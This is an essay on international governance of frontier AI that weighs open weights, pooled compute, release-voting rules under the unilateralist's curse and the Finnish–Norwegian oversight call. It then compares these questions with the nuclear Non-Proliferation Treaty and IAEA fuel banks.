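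Open models can be useful without being huge. Stanford HAI found that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, did about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a closed model nearly 90 times its size. Smaller models need fewer chips, so they suit countries that can't buy many.

Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it and has no right to the next version. The developer could stop publishing its models, or publish only weaker ones. The downloaded copy would keep working but fall further behind each month. Even with all the weights, engineers may be unable to find out what data the model was trained on or whether it has hidden faults. A ministry could run a Chinese or American model entirely on its own computers and still give its citizens answers that reflect another government's views.

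Open weights therefore protect much better against losing access than against falling behind. Protection against losing access may be enough for a school or a tax office.

### Sharing the cost

If 50 governments each trained a similar model, they would waste money they could have spent on clinics or electricity. Some duplication is worth paying for, because a second supplier is useful when the first one fails, but 50 are too many.

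Countries could pool their money to build AI. Ten countries could match Z.ai's $216 million for about $22 million each, although that would cover only computing power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that India begin by hosting multilingual models on its national supercomputers, giving computing credits to partner countries and training their developers. It also recommended coalitions based on shared needs, such as cloud computing or skills, instead of the usual division between North and South.

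But members of a pool have to agree on where to put the computers and who uses them first. If India owned the machines, Bangladesh would depend less on California and more on India. Bangladesh might prefer that, but it would want a vote on how the pool operated and a guarantee that India could not cut it off during a quarrel. So even countries trying to build their own AI may need to share decisions with one another.

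Governments can also bargain for AI they cannot build themselves. South Africa and DR Congo have linked AI to their minerals, and South Africa wants more of the processing to take place in Africa. Minerals may give them less bargaining power than they appear to. Most cobalt goes into batteries and chipmakers need little of it, so a Congolese embargo would hurt carmakers long before it hurt OpenAI.

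A large market gives a country more direct leverage over AI companies. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India could demand better terms, including access to frontier systems and the means to develop them locally. Malaysia could ask the companies that want its land, water and electricity to reserve some computing power for Malaysian developers. Small countries with neither advantage would have to bargain as a group, and a company could try to split it by offering one member a better deal.

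### What a national model cannot do

A country with its own model is still exposed to systems built elsewhere. When the American directive in June shut French users out, they could fall back on Mistral, a French developer. That was a real advantage, but Mistral gave France no say in the American decision and no protection against criminals who use foreign models.

Defenders of self-determination can reply that countries with their own AI expertise protect themselves better. Their engineers can test foreign models, repair vulnerable software and advise diplomats negotiating common rules. This is a good reason to train engineers but a weaker reason to build a national model, because a country can do much of that work with downloaded models.

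Building more AI in more places could also spread dangerous abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a government published the weights of a powerful national model for uses such as schools, criminals could also download it and remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall it.

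Most of what Nigeria and Bangladesh want carries little such danger. A model that translates Hausa or spots diseased rice will not start an epidemic, and it would be unfair to deny it to them because of what a far more powerful system could do. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A limit on the most dangerous models would meet his concern if it bound American and Chinese companies as strictly as Pakistani ones.

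The right that Jaishankar claimed has no such limit, and it may become more dangerous as AI gets cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. The falling cost is the best reply to the claim that useful AI will stay out of reach for poor countries, but it also means that many more governments, companies and criminals will be able to afford abilities that only a few developers have now.

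## The case for keeping frontier decisions in few hands

A person can accept that excluded countries have a fair complaint and still think that giving them a say in decisions about frontier AI would be dangerous. On this view, sharing these decisions more widely would make a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would hurt people in the excluded countries as much as anyone else.

President Trump wants to keep the decisions in American hands, though safety does not seem to be his main reason. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported him saying that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Perfil's *Trump rechaza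 llamados a crear una regulación internacional de la IA* (2026) reported that he thought existing American institutions could deal with any risk. Much of the safety case for keeping decisions in few hands comes from people who want far stricter limits on AI than he does.

### Speed, secrets and rivals

In an emergency, every additional government with a veto can cause delay. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on their council. Suppose a company learns that its new model can shut down power stations. If 20 governments had to approve an order to switch it off, the order couldn't take effect until the last one agreed. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models on the same day it received an order from the US government, which didn't need any foreign government's approval.

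Voters also need information, and some of it is dangerous. A government needs evidence to judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the best evidence may be the instructions the model produced. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections under their agreement could leak sensitive information. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that the disputed action is sometimes the release of information itself, so nobody can brief all the voters without releasing it.

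The atomic bomb shows that this worry is reasonable. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. British scientists joined the American project, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. But an American physicist, Theodore Hall, also gave the Soviets secrets, so secrets would have leaked even if the British had been excluded.

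A government given a say in frontier decisions may also demand access to the technology. If it votes on a model's safety, it can say it needs the weights to check the developer's tests. Britain expected its wartime partnership to give it continuing access to American atomic knowledge. When Congress ended most of the sharing in 1946, Britain went on to build its own bomb. It seems to have wanted the technology more than its veto over American use of the bomb, since it gave up the veto in 1948 in a deal that brought it some technical information.

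The rules for awarding seats could encourage the same ambition. If the council that Scher and colleagues propose later admitted states with particular leverage over AI, a government that wanted a seat would have a reason to gain that leverage, perhaps by building large data centres or a powerful model of its own.

Some new voters might also care more about speed than caution. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* reported that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised the General Assembly light regulation, tax breaks and limited liability for companies operating AI agents. Argentina was also debating a bill to allow non-human corporations. Milei wants Argentina to be the most competitive place in the world to develop AI, and a government with that aim might vote to approve almost anything.

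But Milei objected to giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. That would seem to cover Washington's power over American releases too, so he was not defending the current decision-makers. His position is also close to Trump's, so giving Argentina a vote would add a view that the leading state already holds. Kenya and South Africa called for mandatory testing that same week. Giving more countries a vote could therefore make decisions more or less cautious, depending on which countries were added.

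Rivals might vote in bad faith. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone. The Soviet Union used its veto in the UN's early years to keep new members out. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, while Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. A state that was behind in AI could vote against a rival's safe model to gain time.

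In September 2026, though, the leading state, the United States, was obstructing international oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to such oversight within the UN framework. China risks little by saying so while the United States refuses, and it might be less willing if it had to admit inspectors to its data centres.

### The unilateralist's curse

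Giving more people a right to act has the opposite effect on safety from giving them a right to stop others, but these objections don't distinguish between the two. Bostrom and colleagues explain the difference with a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose several people could each act alone to take a step that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each judges the step independently and may be wrong. The step will happen whenever the most optimistic person approves of it, even if all the others think it is a terrible idea. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

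The danger grows with the number of people who can act. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose five independent judges decide whether to release AI models, and each has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one. How often the group makes each mistake depends heavily on how many judges have to agree.

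| Who must approve a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| One judge chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| At least four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Frontier AI is now closest to the top row. The few companies said to make the decisions each decide largely for themselves. The US government has held back some American models, but it can't hold back Chinese ones. Giving more countries the weights of a dangerous model would make this worse, because everyone with the weights could act alone. National programmes that produced equally dangerous models would also make it worse.

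Giving more countries the power to refuse makes dangerous releases less likely but also blocks more safe models. If all five judges must agree, a dangerous model almost never gets through, but they also block about two in five safe models, one of which might have helped researchers find a malaria vaccine. The share of safe models blocked rises quickly as more judges join. It would reach 88% with 20 judges and practically 100% with 190, about as many as there are governments.

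A majority vote rarely blocks safe models or approves dangerous ones, and it is also less vulnerable to a government voting in bad faith. If one of the five governments always voted no, a unanimity rule would prevent every release, while majority rule would raise the share of safe models blocked from 0.9% to about 5%. If one government always voted yes, as critics might fear of Argentina, majority rule would raise the share of dangerous models approved by the same amount. If any one government could act alone, that government would release every dangerous model.

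The table also applies to emergency shutdowns, which should not require unanimous approval. If each of the five governments wrongly rejected a justified shutdown 10% of the time, requiring unanimity would block 41% of justified shutdowns. Letting any one government order a halt would avoid this, because a dangerous model would keep running only if all five missed the danger.

The drawback of such a right is false alarms, since 41% of safe models would be wrongly halted by at least one of the five governments. If a halt ended after 30 days unless a majority extended it, the first halt would delay the average safe model by only about 12 days. A hostile government could still halt every release unless two governments had to agree to order a halt. With that rule, the results would match the row in which four of the five must approve a release.

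### When the judges make the same mistake

These numbers hold only if the judges make their mistakes independently, and governments often will not. Their experts read the same papers, and the governments may all rely on the same test report, written by the company that wants to release the model.

If the five judges always made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one judge, and every row in the table would show 10% in both columns. Suppose instead that half the time they all follow the same report, which misleads them one time in ten, and half the time they judge independently. A majority would then approve 5.4% of dangerous models instead of 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would lower that only to 5%, and would still block about a quarter of safe models. If any one judge could release a model alone, correlation would help, reducing the share of dangerous models released from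 41% to about 25%.

A new voter adds safety mainly by noticing something the others would miss. One independent laboratory might therefore add much more than twenty ministries reading the same company report. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that majority voting tends to reduce bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

Selection bias among developers weakens the case for leaving decisions to them. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those who can take a step may be skewed in favour of taking it. People who thought the step was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to take it, leaving mostly optimists. The heads of frontier companies decided that building frontier AI was worthwhile. They also profit from releasing it, unlike most foreign governments.

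If benefit sharing made Malawi's health budget depend on AI profits, its government would then have a reason to approve a doubtful model, much as the company would. A fund that paid countries the same amount whether or not a model was released would be less likely to distort their votes.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the theory of the curse, arguing that acting without society's consent has usually done more good than harm. It relies partly on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been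 too obedient for other reasons. Their reply is more convincing for a technology that could kill millions of people, because an inventor who is usually right could still do irreversible harm by being wrong once.

### The dangers of having few deciders

Letting a single party decide is one way to avoid the curse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule that only the tallest person able to take a step may decide whether to take it. The most optimistic member of the group then no longer prevails, but the rule offers no protection against the tallest person's errors and biases. Leaving frontier AI to Washington has the same weakness. The United States has this power because the leading companies are based there, which doesn't show that its officials have better judgement. In the table, a single judge approves 10% of dangerous models, more than ten times as many as a majority does, and nobody else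 can correct the mistake.

The United States also could not be the only decider unless China agreed to stop. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each country follows only its own laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country most in favor of a step is the most likely to allow it.

Some Americans have answered that the United States must therefore win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military advantage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the same year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumption about military advantage for the sake of argument and tries to show that this assumption makes racing a mistake.

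They describe three dangers of a race to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would let the United States defeat any opponent, China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories before it was finished. If the people who built it lost control, they would face something able to defeat a superpower, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, they would have so much power at home that elections and courts might no longer restrain them. The speed and secrecy of a race would also keep the public out of the decisions.

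Katzke and Futerman conclude that the leading states are in a trust dilemma. Each would rather stop if the other also stopped, and races only because it expects the other to race. Reliable inspections could therefore be enough to end the race. They would not be enough in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped.

The argument assumes that states would understand the risks and that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, and either assumption may be false. The second is doubtful because the companies that sell chatbots to schools also build the most capable systems. The argument also supports China's claim to a part in the decisions more strongly than Ghana's, because the United States and China could end the race by agreement without anyone else.

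Even so, the people who run the leading companies no longer seem content to decide alone. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were going to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had just rejected.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The day before Trump's speech, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published an appeal for stronger oversight. Støre had explained his reasoning a few days earlier in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had warned that they were losing control of their products.

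The text, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
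- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify that states keep them, and call states together when a model crosses an agreed level of capability.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed the call at its launch, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. Neither the United States nor China signed.

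The call proposes less power than its title suggests. The institution would bring governments together when a model became dangerous enough, but the text doesn't say they could stop the model. Its signatories would get better information and a chance to object. This would still be a large change for Kenya, which now has no right to either.

It also avoids most of the safety objections. Nobody would receive model weights, no government would get a veto that could delay an emergency shutdown, and trained evaluators could examine the most sensitive material without passing it on to ministers.

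The leading states have shown few signs so far that they will accept it. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said the November summit in Barbados had heeded the call. But campaigners have heard encouraging words before. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) described a petition from more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and other experts for an agreement on AI safety by the end of 2026. A month before that deadline, António Guterres was asking governments for a framework within another year.

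### Whether outsiders will keep the rules

Pakistani foreign minister Dar warned that pacing must not become gatekeeping, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He argued that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. He said everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about managing them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

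Dar's concern is partly about fairness, but it is also practical, because countries that think a safety rule exists to keep them poor have less reason to obey it. They can buy smuggled chips or turn to another supplier. Pakistan has already become a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China is setting up.

Even without a vote on the rules, Argentina could refuse to follow them, and developers could then move there to escape them. Its promise of limited liability would attract reckless companies more than careful ones. Giving Argentina a seat might persuade it to accept common limits, but it could take the seat and still keep its tax breaks and light regulation.

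Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case in which five nations can each carry out a project to cool the planet. Four agree to obey a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to exclude the fifth nation, since it would influence the others without giving anything up. By the same reasoning, a state that wants to vote on AI limits should first agree to obey them, and that would apply to the United States as much as to Argentina.

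People seem to keep rules more easily when they have helped to write them. In 1974, American microbiologists worried about the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and agreed to pause the research. The pause held until February 1975, when they settled on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the microbiologists belonged to one profession in one country and few of them stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting.

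### Which decision rights are safe to share

The safety objections rule out any general right to the weights of a dangerous model. Each new holder can act alone, and one leak is enough to spread the weights to everyone. A country that needs AI for its hospitals can use a less dangerous model, or use the dangerous one through an API.

Sharing control of a frontier AI company's daily work with foreign governments would be unworkable. The company's engineers make many decisions a day about experiments, faults and security. Foreign governments could not follow these decisions without seeing the company's secrets, and waiting for their approval could delay urgent repairs. Even supporters of a strong say for excluded countries have little reason to want this kind of control, because very few of these decisions endanger anyone abroad.

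The objections are much weaker against agreed limits. Governments can negotiate a limit before an emergency, and they don't need to know how to make a weapon to agree that no model should help people make one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that such limits are within reach. It finds that governments share four worries: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that escapes human control. It suggests extra scrutiny for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, testing before release, and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

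That is probably too hopeful. Similar laws in Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento show that governments share a concern, but they don't give any country a right against another country's companies. The figures also hide a large disagreement. The essay would mostly test very large models, while Scher and colleagues would ban training them altogether, starting at one-hundredth of the lower end of the essay's range.

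A right to halt is also defensible if each halt is temporary and more than one government must agree to it. The right is most useful before a release or while a model still runs on the company's own computers, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Governments would still need to decide who holds the right. A small council that rotated its seats among regions could act faster than 190 governments, and its members could use weighted votes to decide whether to extend a halt.

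The right to help set the tests may be the easiest to grant. Kenya, where millions of people keep their money on their phones, could require qualified evaluators to check whether a new model can break into mobile payment systems. The evaluators would tell Kenya whether the model had passed, without revealing the method of attack. They might find a weakness that a company in California would not have thought to check for. Kenya would still need to persuade someone to delay a model that failed, so the right to set tests would be much more useful alongside a right to halt.

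## Do states accept benefits for unequal rights? The nuclear treaty

Most of the world's governments have accepted fewer rights than five others under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The five may keep nuclear weapons, and every other member renounces them. In return, the treaty promises the other members peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. It has 191 members, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The NPT is the usual model for trading AI benefits for restraint.

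### The bargain, article by article

The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin 2010), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out what each group promised.

| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states get them |
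| II | Everyone else | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Everyone else | To accept inspections of their nuclear programmes |
| IV | All members | To respect a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to help one another use it |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament |

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector can count the fuel rods in a reactor, but Article VI sets no date for disarmament, and Article IV doesn't say how much technology anyone must share. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, writes that the negotiators left Article IV vague on purpose. Several countries proposed amendments to add a right to fuel-making technology and a duty to supply fuel, but these failed. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, and the United States had opposed any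 duty to supply.

The treaty also gives the five more power over its rules, because each can block an amendment. The other members once had a strong bargaining tool, because the treaty was to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, in return for further promises on disarmament and on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. After that, the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the five broke those promises.

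### Who pays for the help, and who decides

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes and also helps countries use nuclear technology. Much of this help has little to do with electricity. For example, the agency trains cancer specialists and breeds sterile insects to suppress the flies that spread sleeping sickness. Goodman reports that the agency's yearly spending on this help grew from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. He calculates that this is about 50% more than rising prices, population and membership would explain.

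The agency pays for inspections mainly out of its regular budget, to which every member must contribute. Technical cooperation depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Governments agree on a target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, and the agency suggests how much each should give, but a government can give less. Donors can also pay for projects of their choice. The money for delivering benefits is therefore less reliable than the money for checking that countries are keeping their promises.

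The sums are also small. About 150 countries receive help, so $156 million comes to roughly $1 million each. A large power reactor costs several thousand times as much, and countries that want one usually buy it from a foreign company.

Developing countries have a real say in how the agency works. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote and no veto. The outgoing Board appoints 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, with places for the leading country in each region. All the agency's members elect the other 22, half each year, and spread the seats across regions. The Luxembourg Forum's *Board of Governors Elects New Chair and Other Officers* (2009) lists Cameroon, Kenya, Mongolia and Peru among the countries elected that year. India also had a seat, although it has never joined the NPT.

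These votes cover inspections, budgets and assistance. They give Cameroon no say over how many warheads the United States keeps.

### What the Non-Aligned Movement wants

The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. In the *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), dated 4 May, its NPT members called peaceful nuclear cooperation an integral part of the "grand bargain" that had won the treaty almost universal support.

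They made three main demands. They claimed a sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle, meaning all the steps in making nuclear fuel and dealing with it after use. They asked for an end to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. They also wanted a higher target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, so that the agency could carry out unfunded projects.

Their complaint about exports is largely about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries that agrees on controls stricter than the treaty requires. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, report that the suppliers think clear rules make trade easier by reassuring both sides. Many governments disagree. China, itself a member of the group, proposed resolutions on peaceful uses, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022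 and 2024 with increasing support.

Goodman says there is little evidence that the controls have infringed anyone's rights. He is not neutral, but nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to 31 today, which suggests that the controls have not stopped most peaceful trade. The complaint is stronger for enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel, because the suppliers deliberately make that technology hard to buy.

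The Movement also wants to help set the terms of the benefits. It insists that any decision on international control of the fuel cycle require consensus, which would in effect give every country a veto. It has held this position since at least the dispute over fuel banks, the closest test so far of whether countries will give up a right in exchange for a benefit.

### An offer of fuel for a promise not to make it

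Most power reactors run on uranium in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up 3% to 5%. Nuclear weapons usually need 90% or more, and the same enrichment machines can produce both. A country with its own enrichment plant can therefore obey the treaty and still be close to having a bomb.

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel at a reasonable price to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Exporters would also refuse to sell equipment for either process to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. The treaty already divided its members by whether they were allowed to have the bomb. Bush's plan would have added a second division, between countries that could make fuel and countries that could only buy it.

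Other governments and the nuclear industry soon proposed their own plans. The International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* counted eleven by 2009, mostly from countries that sold fuel. According to Yudin, most never asked buyers to give up enrichment, but three besides Bush's did at some point: another American plan, one from six supplier governments and one from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. Yudin thinks these early conditions helped create a lasting suspicion that every fuel guarantee was an attempt to take away a right.

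Some developing countries feared that the sellers would form a cartel. *Article IV and the nuclear fuel cycle* (Acheson, 2008) reports Indonesia's complaint that the plans were shaped too much by the industry's business interests and the strategic interests of nuclear-capable states. South Africa's ambassador, Leslie Gumbi, told a seminar in 2009 that nobody should presume advanced technology was safe in some countries' hands but not in others'.

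In June 2009 the G-77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, also raised practical objections, which Yudin reprints:

- A reactor can't burn enriched uranium until someone has made it into fuel assemblies, and the design of these often belongs to the company that built the reactor. A country with a guaranteed supply of uranium might still have no usable fuel.
- The guarantees covered only political interruptions. A supplier that cut off a country for political reasons could claim that the problem was technical or commercial.
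- The same supplier could then try to stop the IAEA from releasing the reserve.
- A country could lose access while the Board was considering a report on its nuclear programme, even if the report was a response to unproven allegations.

These are good objections, and they would apply even if the suppliers did not want to keep anyone else out of the business. The objections helped stop the Board from moving ahead that June.

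### Three votes in Vienna

In November 2009 Russia asked the Board to vote on a reserve of 120 tons of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia. The G-77 (2009) said it was too early for any decision and wanted all the agency's members to decide by consensus. The Board usually works by consensus too, but it voted on this reserve and, over the next 16 months, on two more guarantees.

| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Absent |
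|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, November 2009 | 23 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Bank owned by the IAEA, December 2010 | 28 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| British guarantee of enrichment services, March 2011 | 26 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against the Angarsk reserve. India, Kenya and Turkey abstained. A diplomat told Horner that these countries feared the plan could erode their rights under Article IV.

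Yet Russia had not asked anyone to give up enrichment, and the resolution said the plan would in no way affect those rights. The countries that voted no seem to have worried that once a guaranteed supply existed, suppliers could argue that nobody had a good reason to build another enrichment plant.

Some of them also had industries to protect. Trend notes that Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had enrichment programmes, and South Africa had once had one. But Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela were defending a right they were not using, and they had no nuclear power stations in which to use the fuel on offer.

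The countries that refused gave up almost nothing, so the vote is weaker evidence than it looks. A government that turns down fuel for a reactor it doesn't have might well accept medicine or electricity on the same terms. Other developing countries, including Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Mongolia, voted for the reserve.

The IAEA Board approved the agency's own fuel bank more easily in December 2010. The bank's founding document promised that a country could buy from it without giving up the right to make its own fuel. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, quotes a European diplomat saying that the United States had lobbied hard and that some strong opponents had left the Board.

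The voting record supports the diplomat's second point, because none of the eight opponents of Angarsk voted yes. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board, Pakistan was absent, and the other four abstained. India did switch from abstaining to voting yes, and said it would like to take part in such schemes as a supplier, which seems to be why it changed its vote.

Opposition continued after that. In March 2011 Britain proposed that suppliers promise not to interrupt enrichment services for political reasons. AFP (2011) reported that eight countries abstained, including Peru and Singapore, which had voted for the IAEA bank three months earlier.

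### A bank without customers

The bank took nine more years to open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, had offered $50 million in 2006 if governments gave another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates did so, and Kazakhstan offered a site at a metal plant in Oskemen. The IAEA received the first uranium there in October 2019 and the last in December. The bank holds 90 tons, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years.

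The IAEA bank's designers addressed one of the main worries about foreign help, that the giver might take it back. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Arms Control Today (2015) reported that the agency had always intended to be able to release it without asking the country it came from. Russia's reserve gives buyers less protection because the uranium stays in Russia until someone needs it. But the IAEA bank sells only to countries that have all their nuclear activities under inspection and no inspection dispute before the Board. These conditions excluded Iran, whose envoy called the bank "a new problem".

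No country appears to have used the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported, some time after the bank opened, that no country had requested any uranium, according to the plant that stores it. The bank is a last resort and the ordinary fuel market works well, so the lack of requests doesn't mean the bank has failed. But it is hard to tell whether the bank has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium.

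At least one country has accepted something close to Bush's original terms. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a nuclear agreement with the United States. It then bought four reactors from South Korea, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity. The Emirates had money, a choice of suppliers and a need for the fuel. It also got a promise that it could reopen the agreement if the United States gave a neighbour better terms. A country in that position has little reason to feel cheated when it gives up a right.

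Most developing countries have remained wary of fuel guarantees. In their May 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned members urged caution about them in almost the same words the G-77 had used in 2009. By then, three such guarantees had existed for years without taking away any country's right to enrich uranium.

### Whether nuclear help spread nuclear weapons

The bargain made sense for countries that wanted to stop the spread of the bomb only if peaceful help did not make bombs easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help under more of these agreements were more likely to later start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats.

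*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that countries receiving projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle through the IAEA's programme were more likely to pursue weapons. This should not count against the rest of the programme, since a radiotherapy machine does little to help a country build a bomb.

Both findings have the same weakness. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for peaceful help first, so the wish for weapons may explain the help rather than the reverse. Fuhrmann tried to separate the two effects statistically, but only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can change the results.

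Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Matthew Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the danger came from the most sensitive help, such as weapon designs or enrichment plants. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He argued that a programme makes building a bomb technically easier but politically harder, because foreign governments watch it more closely and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

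The studies are more consistent than they first appear. Help with enrichment or reprocessing is dangerous, but most other help probably isn't. This supports the suppliers' decision to treat enrichment differently, but it doesn't justify leaving that decision to the countries that already enrich.

None of this research shows that peaceful help persuaded countries to give up weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries with no interest in them were more likely to join. But this result concerns the treaty as a whole, and inspections or other members' restraint may have mattered far more than assistance.

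### India's refusal

India helped negotiate the NPT and then refused to sign it. In 1967 its ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, told the other negotiators that countries without nuclear weapons could tolerate apartheid in weapons but not in the peaceful use of nuclear technology. At that stage India was objecting partly to limits on the benefits it could get from the technology.

The objection later broadened. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that if nuclear weapons kept the five and their allies safe, nobody could fairly tell India to do without them. He wanted either disarmament or equal security for everyone, and more help with reactors would have provided neither.

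India had security reasons as well as principled ones for rejecting the NPT. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty would have let China keep its nuclear weapons while forbidding India to build any. A government can more easily complain about inequality when the complaint also supports what it wants to do, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

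India suffered a great deal at first for refusing to join the treaty. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and for decades India had trouble buying reactors and fuel. But in 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, at the urging of the United States. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection and promised not to test again, but it kept its weapons.

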